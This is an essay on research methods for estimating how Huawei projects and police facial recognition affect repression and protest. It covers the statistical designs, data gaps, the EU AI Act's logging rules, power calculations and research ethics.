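Yiqing Xu also notes that the method needs more years of pre-treatment data than difference-in-differences does, and that it extrapolates without warning. Suppose C had gone from 3 to 13 to 23 days before the project. Its sensitivity would be 10, far above any untreated country's, yet the method would still predict 43 days for year 4. The original synthetic control method, which builds a comparison by weighting untreated countries, would fail visibly here. Carter and Carter require a minimum of only five years of data before a project, which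 is short for estimating both a country's usual level and its sensitivity to several patterns. Their results hold for minimums of three to eight years.

The choice of variant can also affect the estimates. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues with two strong hidden patterns, the standard factor model recovered the true effects, while matrix completion left some bias. The simulated data came from a factor model, so the test favoured the standard version. Researchers should therefore run both variants on the Huawei data.

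### Estimates for autocracies and democracies

Carter and Carter estimated effects separately for autocracies and democracies, comparing each group with countries of the same type that had no recorded project. The table gives their results for countries that received at least $1 million, with standard errors in brackets. Positive numbers mean more repression.

| Outcome | Autocracies | Democracies |
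|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.077 (0.052) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) |
| Arrests for online content | 0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) |

All four estimates for autocracies are statistically significant, and none of those for democracies is. The average autocracy scores 0.94 on filtering and the average democracy −1.28, a gap of 2.22. The filtering estimate of 0.399 is 18 percent of that gap. Carter and Carter put the effects at 20 to 25 percent of the gap for filtering, shutdowns and monitoring, and about 10 percent for arrests. The effects took a year or two to appear. For filtering, shutdowns and monitoring, they were also larger for bigger projects, as one would expect if the equipment mattered.

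If the two groups of regimes are treated as independent, their estimates for filtering and shutdowns differ by about three standard errors. The difference for social media monitoring is 0.395 − 0.203 = 0.192, with a standard error of about 0.21, so it could easily be chance. The data therefore do not establish that Huawei projects affect monitoring, the outcome closest to surveillance, less in democracies.

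The standard errors may be unreliable. Yiqing Xu's original method for calculating them assumes that random variation is equally large in treated and untreated countries, and *Inference for Factor Model Based ATE* (2018) argues that this is probably false when treatment is not random. Resampling whole countries, as Liu and colleagues recommend, avoids that assumption.

The results also depend on the design. In a 2022 working paper on Africa, Carter and Carter used three methods. With generalized synthetic control, they found no significant effect in autocracies for projects of at least $500,000, and clear effects on all four outcomes only when the threshold reached $10 million, which seven countries met. With difference-in-differences, they found a significant fall in social media monitoring in autocracies at the lowest threshold, and a large rise in internet shutdowns in democracies at the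 highest threshold, which only three democracies met. The global study covers many more countries, which makes its estimates more credible, but the African results show how much a few cases can affect the estimates.

### Testing the Huawei estimates

#### Hidden contracts

Huawei's contracts often require secrecy. In Mauritius, the contract for a safe-city project obliged the police to invoke confidentiality when civil society groups asked about it. Some countries in the comparison group therefore probably have Huawei equipment too. If τ is the true effect and p is the share of the comparison group that secretly has the equipment, then

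estimated effect = τ − pτ = (1 − p)τ

If the true effect is 0.4 and a quarter of the comparison group was treated without the data recording it, the estimate is 0.3. The unrecorded share could be large, because Carter and Carter cite a count of Huawei safe-city systems in more than 100 countries by 2019, but only 40 countries in their data received a project worth $250,000 or more.

They conclude that their estimates are a lower bound, which holds only if nothing else pushes the estimates upward. Secrecy could do so if journalists and researchers mostly uncover contracts in countries where a surveillance scandal has drawn attention. The recorded recipients would then be more repressive than the unrecorded ones, and the estimates would be too high.

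#### Networks are not AI

Communications projects make up 90 percent of the total value. Huawei's networks often include equipment for deep packet inspection, which reads internet traffic and can block it. Researchers have documented such equipment in 72 countries and its use for censorship in at least 18. Blocking a website or switching off the internet does not require machine learning, and none of the four outcomes measures facial recognition or attendance at protests. Carter and Carter's study is evidence about digital infrastructure in general. Its relevance to AI depends on how many of the projects included AI, which is not in the records. Carter and Carter use a project's value as a stand-in for its contents, but a loan for a mobile network can cost far more than a system of smart cameras.

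They also found no evidence that Huawei projects led to more protest. They leave the question of whether the projects reduce protest to future research.

#### Raters who know about the deal

Expert ratings may reflect what the raters already know about a country's surveillance, which would produce an effect even if the equipment was never used. Carter and Carter tested whether Chinese aid, loans and weapons have similar effects on the ratings and found no such effects. Raters therefore do not seem to mark countries down simply for being close to China. But a Huawei contract, unlike aid for a railway, gives them a reason to expect more surveillance.

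The results also hold with ratings from Freedom House, whose analysts could make the same assumption. Shutdowns are the easiest outcome to check, because outsiders can observe when a country goes offline. The campaign group Access Now counted 78 shutdowns in 27 countries in 2016 and 283 in 39 countries in 2023. Replacing the expert rating with such counts would show whether the estimate for shutdowns reflects actual shutdowns or the experts' expectations, although the counts start well after 2005, when some of the projects began.

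#### Loans, aid and engineers

Huawei projects often come with cheap loans from China's Exim Bank, and countries that already receive Chinese aid get more of these projects. If the loans helped a government pay its security forces, an estimate of the project's effect on repression would include the effect of the loans. Carter and Carter's results for other Chinese finance are evidence against this explanation, as is their finding that internet access, broadband and telephone lines had no effect on repression by themselves. In the African study, controlling for aid, finance and weapons changed the results little.

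Those checks do not separate the effect of the equipment from that of the training and staff Huawei supplies with it. They also cannot rule out that a ruler sought out Huawei after deciding to tighten control. Carter and Carter ran a placebo test that hides the last few years before each project and checks whether the method predicts them correctly. The predictions were correct, so repression was probably not rising steadily beforehand. But the test would miss a ruler who suddenly decided to crack down and bought the equipment in the same year. Liu and colleagues also warn that, with little data, finding no significant gap between predicted and actual repression does not prove that there is none. They recommend testing whether the gap is small enough to ignore.

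### From China before 2020 to other states and newer AI

The Chinese studies measured an effect where police are numerous, courts do not stop them, and neighbourhood workers follow up alerts. A researcher who wants to apply the result elsewhere needs to know how much it depends on those conditions. Suppose that facial recognition prevents 6 protests a year in cities with enough people to act on alerts and 1 in cities without. If 80 percent of Chinese cities have enough, the average effect in China is

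0.8 × (−6) + 0.2 × (−1) = −5

In a country where only 10 percent of cities do, it is

0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.5

The same software has an effect less than a third as large in one country as in the other. This calculation requires an estimate for each type of city, which the main Chinese study does not provide, and it assumes that no other differences between the two countries matter.

Countries differ in police capacity. Carter and Carter, drawing on press reports, describe how Ugandan police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician and opposition leader, and then needed help using it from Huawei engineers who shared their office. Foreign staff can make up for a lack of skills, at least for a few targets. Police already knew who Wine was, so their task was different from identifying people at a demonstration with facial recognition. Where opposition parties are legal and their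 leaders are public figures, identification tools may help police less than they do in China, where the organiser of a land protest can be unknown to the authorities.

Courts and other checks may also limit how governments use surveillance technology. In Costa Rica, one of the largest recipients of Huawei projects, President Carlos Alvarado quietly set up a unit that collected confidential personal data from other state bodies. Prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, senior officials resigned, and Alvarado disbanded the unit. In Zambia, by contrast, the security forces of an elected government used Huawei technology to track and arrest journalists. Carter and Carter found that democracies with an active civil society, the rule of law and free media were less likely to use Huawei projects for repression. They used difference-in-differences because generalized synthetic control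 cannot estimate such interactions, so this result relies on parallel trends.

The Chinese contract data end in 2019 and the Huawei data in 2017, before language models could read and summarise large volumes of messages. Newer AI may ease a shortage of analysts without easing a shortage of officers. Suppose that software flags 1,000 posts a week, 50 of them by different protest organisers. Analysts can read 100 posts, and officers can visit 20 people. If the analysts choose posts at random, they find about 5 organisers, and officers visit all 5. A language model that reads every post correctly finds all 50, but officers can visit only 20 until the police hire more of them.

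In this example, the newer AI matters most in a state with few analysts and spare officers, and the Chinese estimates would understate its effect there. It would change little in a state where a shortage of officers already limits repression. Deterrence may work differently, since people can fear a system that reads everything even if officers never visit them. No study has yet measured either effect for language models.

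## What a rigorous study would need

Researchers who study AI surveillance have mostly had to use purchase records and protest counts. The places that bought the equipment often did so because of unrest, and protest counts vary enormously between places. Both problems have partial remedies, and in some cases the data or opportunity needed to apply them already exists.

### Records of use

The best evidence of deployment would be a log of when police switched a system on, how many searches they ran, how many matches came back and what officers did about them. Contract and installation dates are a poor substitute. In Croydon, in south London, the Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition on fixed cameras from October 2025 to March 2026. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations, or one every 35 minutes.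 If that rate covers the time when the cameras were scanning, they ran for about 100 hours, or 2 percent of the six months. A researcher who knew only the installation date would count the whole period as treated. That may be right for studying deterrence, since passers-by may not know whether the cameras are on, but it is wrong for studying interception, which can happen only while the cameras are scanning.

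Use can also fall sharply while the contract stays the same. Detroit police used facial recognition nine times in 2025, 91 percent less than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department had tightened its rules in August 2024, after three people misidentified by the software sued the city.

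Audits can recover some past use of facial recognition. BridgeDetroit, a local news site, reports that one of the Detroit settlements called for an audit of cases going back to 2017. But courts and plaintiffs demand audits where something has gone wrong, so the police forces involved are not typical. And auditors can check only the searches that officers recorded. Taliaferro (2025), in *Facing the Facts*, notes that the leaders of some American police departments did not know that their officers were using facial recognition. When Boston banned it in 2020, the city claimed never to have used it, but documents the American Civil Liberties Union had obtained described many uses by Boston detectives.

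#### What European police must record

The European Union's AI Act requires police to document their use of biometric systems, but researchers will see little of that documentation. The European Commission's *Article 49*, the official text of the registration rules, requires public authorities to register high-risk AI systems in an EU database before using them. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can access the section for police biometric systems. A police force fills in only three fields of its own there, none of which covers how often it uses the system.

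The EU AI Act bans live facial recognition by police in public places except for three purposes, such as finding a victim of trafficking or preventing a terrorist attack. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that each country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and that police must notify two national authorities of every use. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the rules for using facial recognition on recorded footage.

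| Police activity | What police must record or report | Who can see it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a high-risk biometric system | An entry in the EU database | The Commission and certain national authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| Live recognition in public places | A notice of every use | Two national authorities, which report yearly to the Commission; the Commission publishes totals | 2 February 2025 |
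| Searching recorded footage | A note of each search in the police file, system logs kept for at least six months, and a yearly report | National authorities, without sensitive operational data | 2 December 2027 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for recorded footage to the date in the table. It did not postpone registration, but it postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much police have to register before December 2027. Public authorities with older systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

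Even then, a yearly total will not show whether searches rose in the month of a protest, and police may delete their logs after six months. The authorities could solve much of this problem by releasing the number of searches per police force and quarter, without names or case details, or by running researchers' code on the restricted records. The main obstacle is the exemption for sensitive operational data, which a police force could stretch to cover almost anything to do with protests.

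European records will not help with the countries where repression is worst. Russian law did not require police to record the searches that led them to Glukhin. In China, researchers could look for contracts to maintain or upgrade earlier systems, since a police department is unlikely to pay for repairs to equipment it has stopped using.

### Deployments that unrest did not cause

Even with better records, researchers would need cases in which something unrelated to protest switched a system on or off, because police buy surveillance technology after protests.

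City bans on police facial recognition in the United States are one candidate. Taliaferro's undergraduate thesis uses difference-in-differences to compare crime in 293 Massachusetts municipalities, eight of which adopted bans between June 2019 and December 2021. Of 12 measures of crime, only damage to property changed noticeably after a ban. It rose by 4.2 incidents a month per 100,000 residents, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.7 to 9.2. That is significant only at the 10 percent level, and with 12 tests, about one should pass by chance even if the bans did nothing. A before-and-after comparison of cities across the country was no clearer, with damage to property rising in the three days after a ban but falling over thirty days.

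Taliaferro attributes the weak results mainly to the small number of bans. They may also be weak because some bans changed nothing. Records of requests to the state's database of licence photographs include police from Boston, Brookline, Cambridge and Somerville, but none from the other four cities with bans. If only half of the bans ended any use, the average effect of a ban is half the effect of stopping use. Police in Revere, Chelsea, Newton, Dedham and Needham, which had no bans, also made requests. Comparing these five places with the four that made requests and then banned the technology would be a cleaner test, although a comparison of nine places could detect only a very large effect.

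Bans on facial recognition are less suitable for studying protest than for studying crime. Boston passed its ban on 24 June 2020, a month after a police officer murdered George Floyd and protests spread across the country. If the protests helped bring about the ban, a study would again face reverse causation. Somerville, Brookline, Northampton and Cambridge had passed bans by January 2020, but the pandemic reached them in March, and its effects on protest could be confused with those of the bans.

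Studies of adoption have more data but are more prone to selection bias. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) summarises a study of 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Rates of felony violence and homicide fell after police adopted facial recognition, and the researchers found no sign that it had widened racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. But police departments chose when to adopt, and a department that buys new software may also be improving its detective work in other ways. The reductions were also larger in cities that adopted early, and the standard regression for staggered adoption can give misleading estimates when effects differ in this way.

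In a student thesis, Gao used Milwaukee as the comparison city and found no correlation between facial recognition and homicide, robbery, assault, theft or criminal damage. With only one comparison city, any event that affected crime just in Milwaukee could be mistaken for an effect of the software or could hide a real one. None of these studies measured protest.

#### Court cases, budgets and outages

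Detroit is better suited to a study of protest, because its stricter rules resulted from lawsuits over wrong facial recognition matches. The rules also apply to searches and leave street cameras and officers in place, so a change in protest would point to the software. But Detroit is only one city, and its police used the software about 100 times a year, so it is unlikely to have had much influence on protest.

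Andirin and colleagues used changes in the prices of countries' commodity exports, which affect a government's income for reasons unrelated to unrest at home. When prices rose, governments prevented more protest but did not suppress more. A windfall cannot isolate the effect of AI, however, because a richer government can hire officers and informers as well as buy software, so prevention could rise without any AI.

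A grant that pays only for facial recognition would be more useful, especially if an arbitrary cutoff determines who gets it. Suppose a government funds systems in cities with more than 100,000 residents. Cities with 99,000 and 101,000 residents should be much alike, so a difference in protest between them would probably come from the grant. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. But few cities lie close to any such cutoff, and other programmes may use the same one.

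An outage at a supplier would switch off recognition while the cameras kept recording. If a fault disabled the software in 50 Chinese prefectures for two days, researchers would normally expect fewer than three events during the outage, based on 2.4 recorded events per prefecture per quarter. That is too few for any comparison. Researchers could count arrests or identifications instead, if police released them. This would measure the effect of recognition on interception but not on deterrence, because the public would not know about the fault and would be as afraid as before.

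#### Rollouts in random order

Few police forces can install a system everywhere at once. Chicago, for example, opened its real-time crime centres, which combine camera feeds with other police data, in different districts over three years. If officials chose the order by lot, the early and late districts would differ only by chance, and the late ones would be a fair comparison until they got the system. Protests can move between neighbouring districts, so it would be safer to randomise the order across whole cities.

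Police usually prefer to start where they see the greatest need. The Metropolitan Police chose Croydon partly because of its high crime, so crime there might have fallen back towards its average without the cameras. Officials could still choose at random among places they consider equally urgent.

It would also be unethical for researchers to help a government randomise surveillance of its opponents, even if the government agreed to let them publish the results. Random rollouts are therefore realistic mainly in countries where courts constrain the police, and evidence from dictatorships will still depend on chance differences in funding and timing.

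### Enough data

Even a perfectly random deployment may give no answer if protest counts vary too much. In the data that Beraja and colleagues used, unrest averages 2.4 events per prefecture and quarter, with a standard deviation of 18.5. Suppose that officials had drawn lots to give facial recognition to 172 of the 344 prefectures, and that researchers then compared the two groups in a single quarter. The standard error of the difference would be

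18.5 × √(1/172 + 1/172) = 2.0 events

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect that is significant at the 5 percent level. This is the study's power, and it requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors:

2.8 × 2.0 = 5.6 events

The average prefecture has only 2.4 events of unrest. Even if facial recognition ended all unrest in half of China's prefectures, this study would more likely than not fail to detect the effect. To detect a fall of one fifth, or 0.48 events, researchers would need about 23,000 prefectures in each group.

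Panel data, which follow the same places over time, help in two ways. Fixed effects remove the lasting differences between prefectures, and averaging over many quarters evens out some of the random ups and downs. If the correlation of 0.30 between one quarter's unrest and the next comes entirely from lasting differences, then with 12 quarters before the deployment and 12 after it, the smallest difference that researchers could reliably detect is

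2.8 × 18.5 × √(0.70 × (1/12 + 1/12)) × √(1/172 + 1/172) = 1.9 events

If the correlation instead comes from surges that fade over the following months, the gain is smaller:

| Design, with 172 prefectures in each group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 5.6 events |
| 12 quarters before and 12 after, if surges fade | 3.0 events |
| 12 quarters before and 12 after, if differences last | 1.9 events |

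Both panel designs are far better than a single quarter of data, but a fall of one fifth is still four to six times too small for them to detect.

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Suppose the true fall is 0.48 events and the standard error is 0.68, as in the last row of the table. Only an estimate of at least 1.96 × 0.68 = 1.3 events would be significant, and that is nearly three times the true effect. A researcher who published only significant results would therefore always overstate the effect.

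A measure of protest that varies less relative to its mean would help more than additional years. The standard deviation in these data is 7.6 times the mean. If a better record cut that ratio to 2, the panel designs could detect a fall of one fifth with between 180 and 450 prefectures in each group, and China has almost enough. Social media records might come closer to that ratio, especially if researchers combined them with a second list to estimate the missing protests. But the Weibo data end too early to cover the later AI purchases.

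### Allowing for trends that are not parallel

When officials do not assign deployments at random, most studies assume parallel trends, meaning that the gap between the treated and comparison groups would have stayed the same without the deployment. Checking earlier years cannot prove this assumption, but researchers can calculate how badly it would have to fail to overturn their result. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) proposes a way to do this by assuming instead that the gap would not have changed much faster than it did in earlier years.

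Suppose that difference-in-differences gives an effect of −3 protests in the first year of a surveillance system. In the years before, the gap in protests between adopting and other counties never changed by more than 1 from one year to the next. If it would have changed by at most 1 again without the system, the true effect lies between −4 and −2. The uncertainty grows with time, because the gap can drift further each year:

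| Largest yearly change in the gap without the system | Range if the estimate is −3 in year 1 | Range if the estimate is −3 in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (parallel trends) | −3 | −3 |
| 1 (as large as any earlier change) | −4 to −2 | −6 to 0 |
| 2 | −5 to −1 | −9 to +3 |
| 3 | −6 to 0 | −12 to +6 |

The first-year result holds unless the two groups drifted apart three times as fast as they ever had before, but the third-year result fails if they drifted apart only as fast as they once had. The ranges are wider in real applications because they also include sampling error.

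If the gap had been changing steadily, it makes more sense to extend the trend. For example, if protests in the adopting counties were already falling by one a year relative to the others, extending that trend changes the first-year effect from −3 to −2. Researchers can then ask how much the trend would have had to steepen to bring the effect to zero.

Xu's study of street cameras would be a good place to apply the method, but it would also expose the method's main weakness. Earlier years are a guide only if they contained shocks as large as the later ones, and the crackdown after Xi Jinping's rise in 2012 may have been larger than any earlier shock. Researchers would have to judge how much larger, because they couldn't determine it from the data.

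### Preregistration, shared code and the people in the data

A researcher who tries many outcomes and methods will eventually find a significant result by chance. Preregistration limits this by having the researcher publish the main outcome, sample and regression before seeing any results. A plan for the Massachusetts study would have named one of the 12 crime measures as the main test. A plan for the Chinese weather estimate could have specified the median over 100 random seeds instead of the result from one.

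Contracts and protest records are often already public, so nobody can verify that a researcher wrote the analysis plan before looking at the data. Researchers can write the plan before a new source opens, such as the first European reports on recorded footage. They can also develop the analysis on half of the prefectures and run it once on the other half, but that makes the shortage of data worse.

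Sharing data and code lets others find mistakes and try different analytical choices. Search logs are harder to share because they contain the faces and names of people whom police searched for, including those the software matched wrongly. Such data can also leak. Taliaferro cites a 2024 breach at an Australian company that supplied facial recognition to bars and clubs. Researchers should ask for counts and leave the names with the police or a regulator. A secure archive can run the shared code on the restricted records, so others can check the results without seeing the records.

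Counts can still identify people. If a table lists one search and one arrest in a small town in March, everyone there may know who it was, so researchers should combine data from small towns or short periods. A study of protests within 200 metres of a camera needs their exact locations, which together with a date and a video could lead police to an organiser. Researchers could instead publish each protest's distance from the nearest camera and leave out its coordinates.

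The findings may also be useful to police. For example, police could use a study that shows how many cameras recognition software needs to work when deciding what to buy. Researchers can reduce this risk by leaving out operational details, such as which kinds of organisers the software tends to miss, but they cannot eliminate it without withholding the result.

### Other harms from AI

Much of the evidence about AI's other effects on society comes from lists of incidents. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects cases, mostly from news reports, in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Such lists are useful for discovering what can go wrong, but they don't record the total number of deployments or show what would have happened without AI.

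Suppose that reports of fraud with cloned voices rise from 100 to 150 in a year while use of voice-cloning tools triples. Reports per use have then halved. If the criminals would have committed 120 of the 150 frauds anyway with an ordinary phone call, the technology caused the other 30. A list of incidents records the 150 frauds, but not how often the tools were used or how many frauds they caused. Even the increase may not be real if victims became more willing to report fraud during the year.

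The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and a large international group of experts, similarly finds that the misuse of AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

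Studying these harms, like studying surveillance, requires records of use, and AI companies hold most of them. The companies could publish how many people use a feature, by country and month, which would at least give researchers the denominator for calculating rates. Chatbot conversations can be as sensitive as police search logs, so they require the same precautions.

Variation in access to AI is often easier to find when studying other effects than when studying repression. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority caused ChatGPT to go offline there for about a month over privacy concerns unrelated to outcomes such as students' grades or programmers' output. Companies also launch products in some countries before others. To study the effect on jobs, an employer can give a tool to a random half of its staff, which raises few of the ethical problems of randomising surveillance. Researchers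 studying slower effects, such as changes in trust in the news, will mostly have to compare trends, and the same sensitivity analysis for parallel trends applies.

Rare harms require the most data. If one person in 100,000 suffers a particular mental health crisis in a given year and heavy chatbot use doubles that risk, researchers would need about 2.4 million heavy users and as many comparable people who are not heavy users to detect the increase reliably. Only AI companies and perhaps a few national health systems have records on that scale. For a harm that has never happened, such as an epidemic started with AI's help, researchers have no outcomes to compare and must rely on forecasts and on tests of what AI systems can do.
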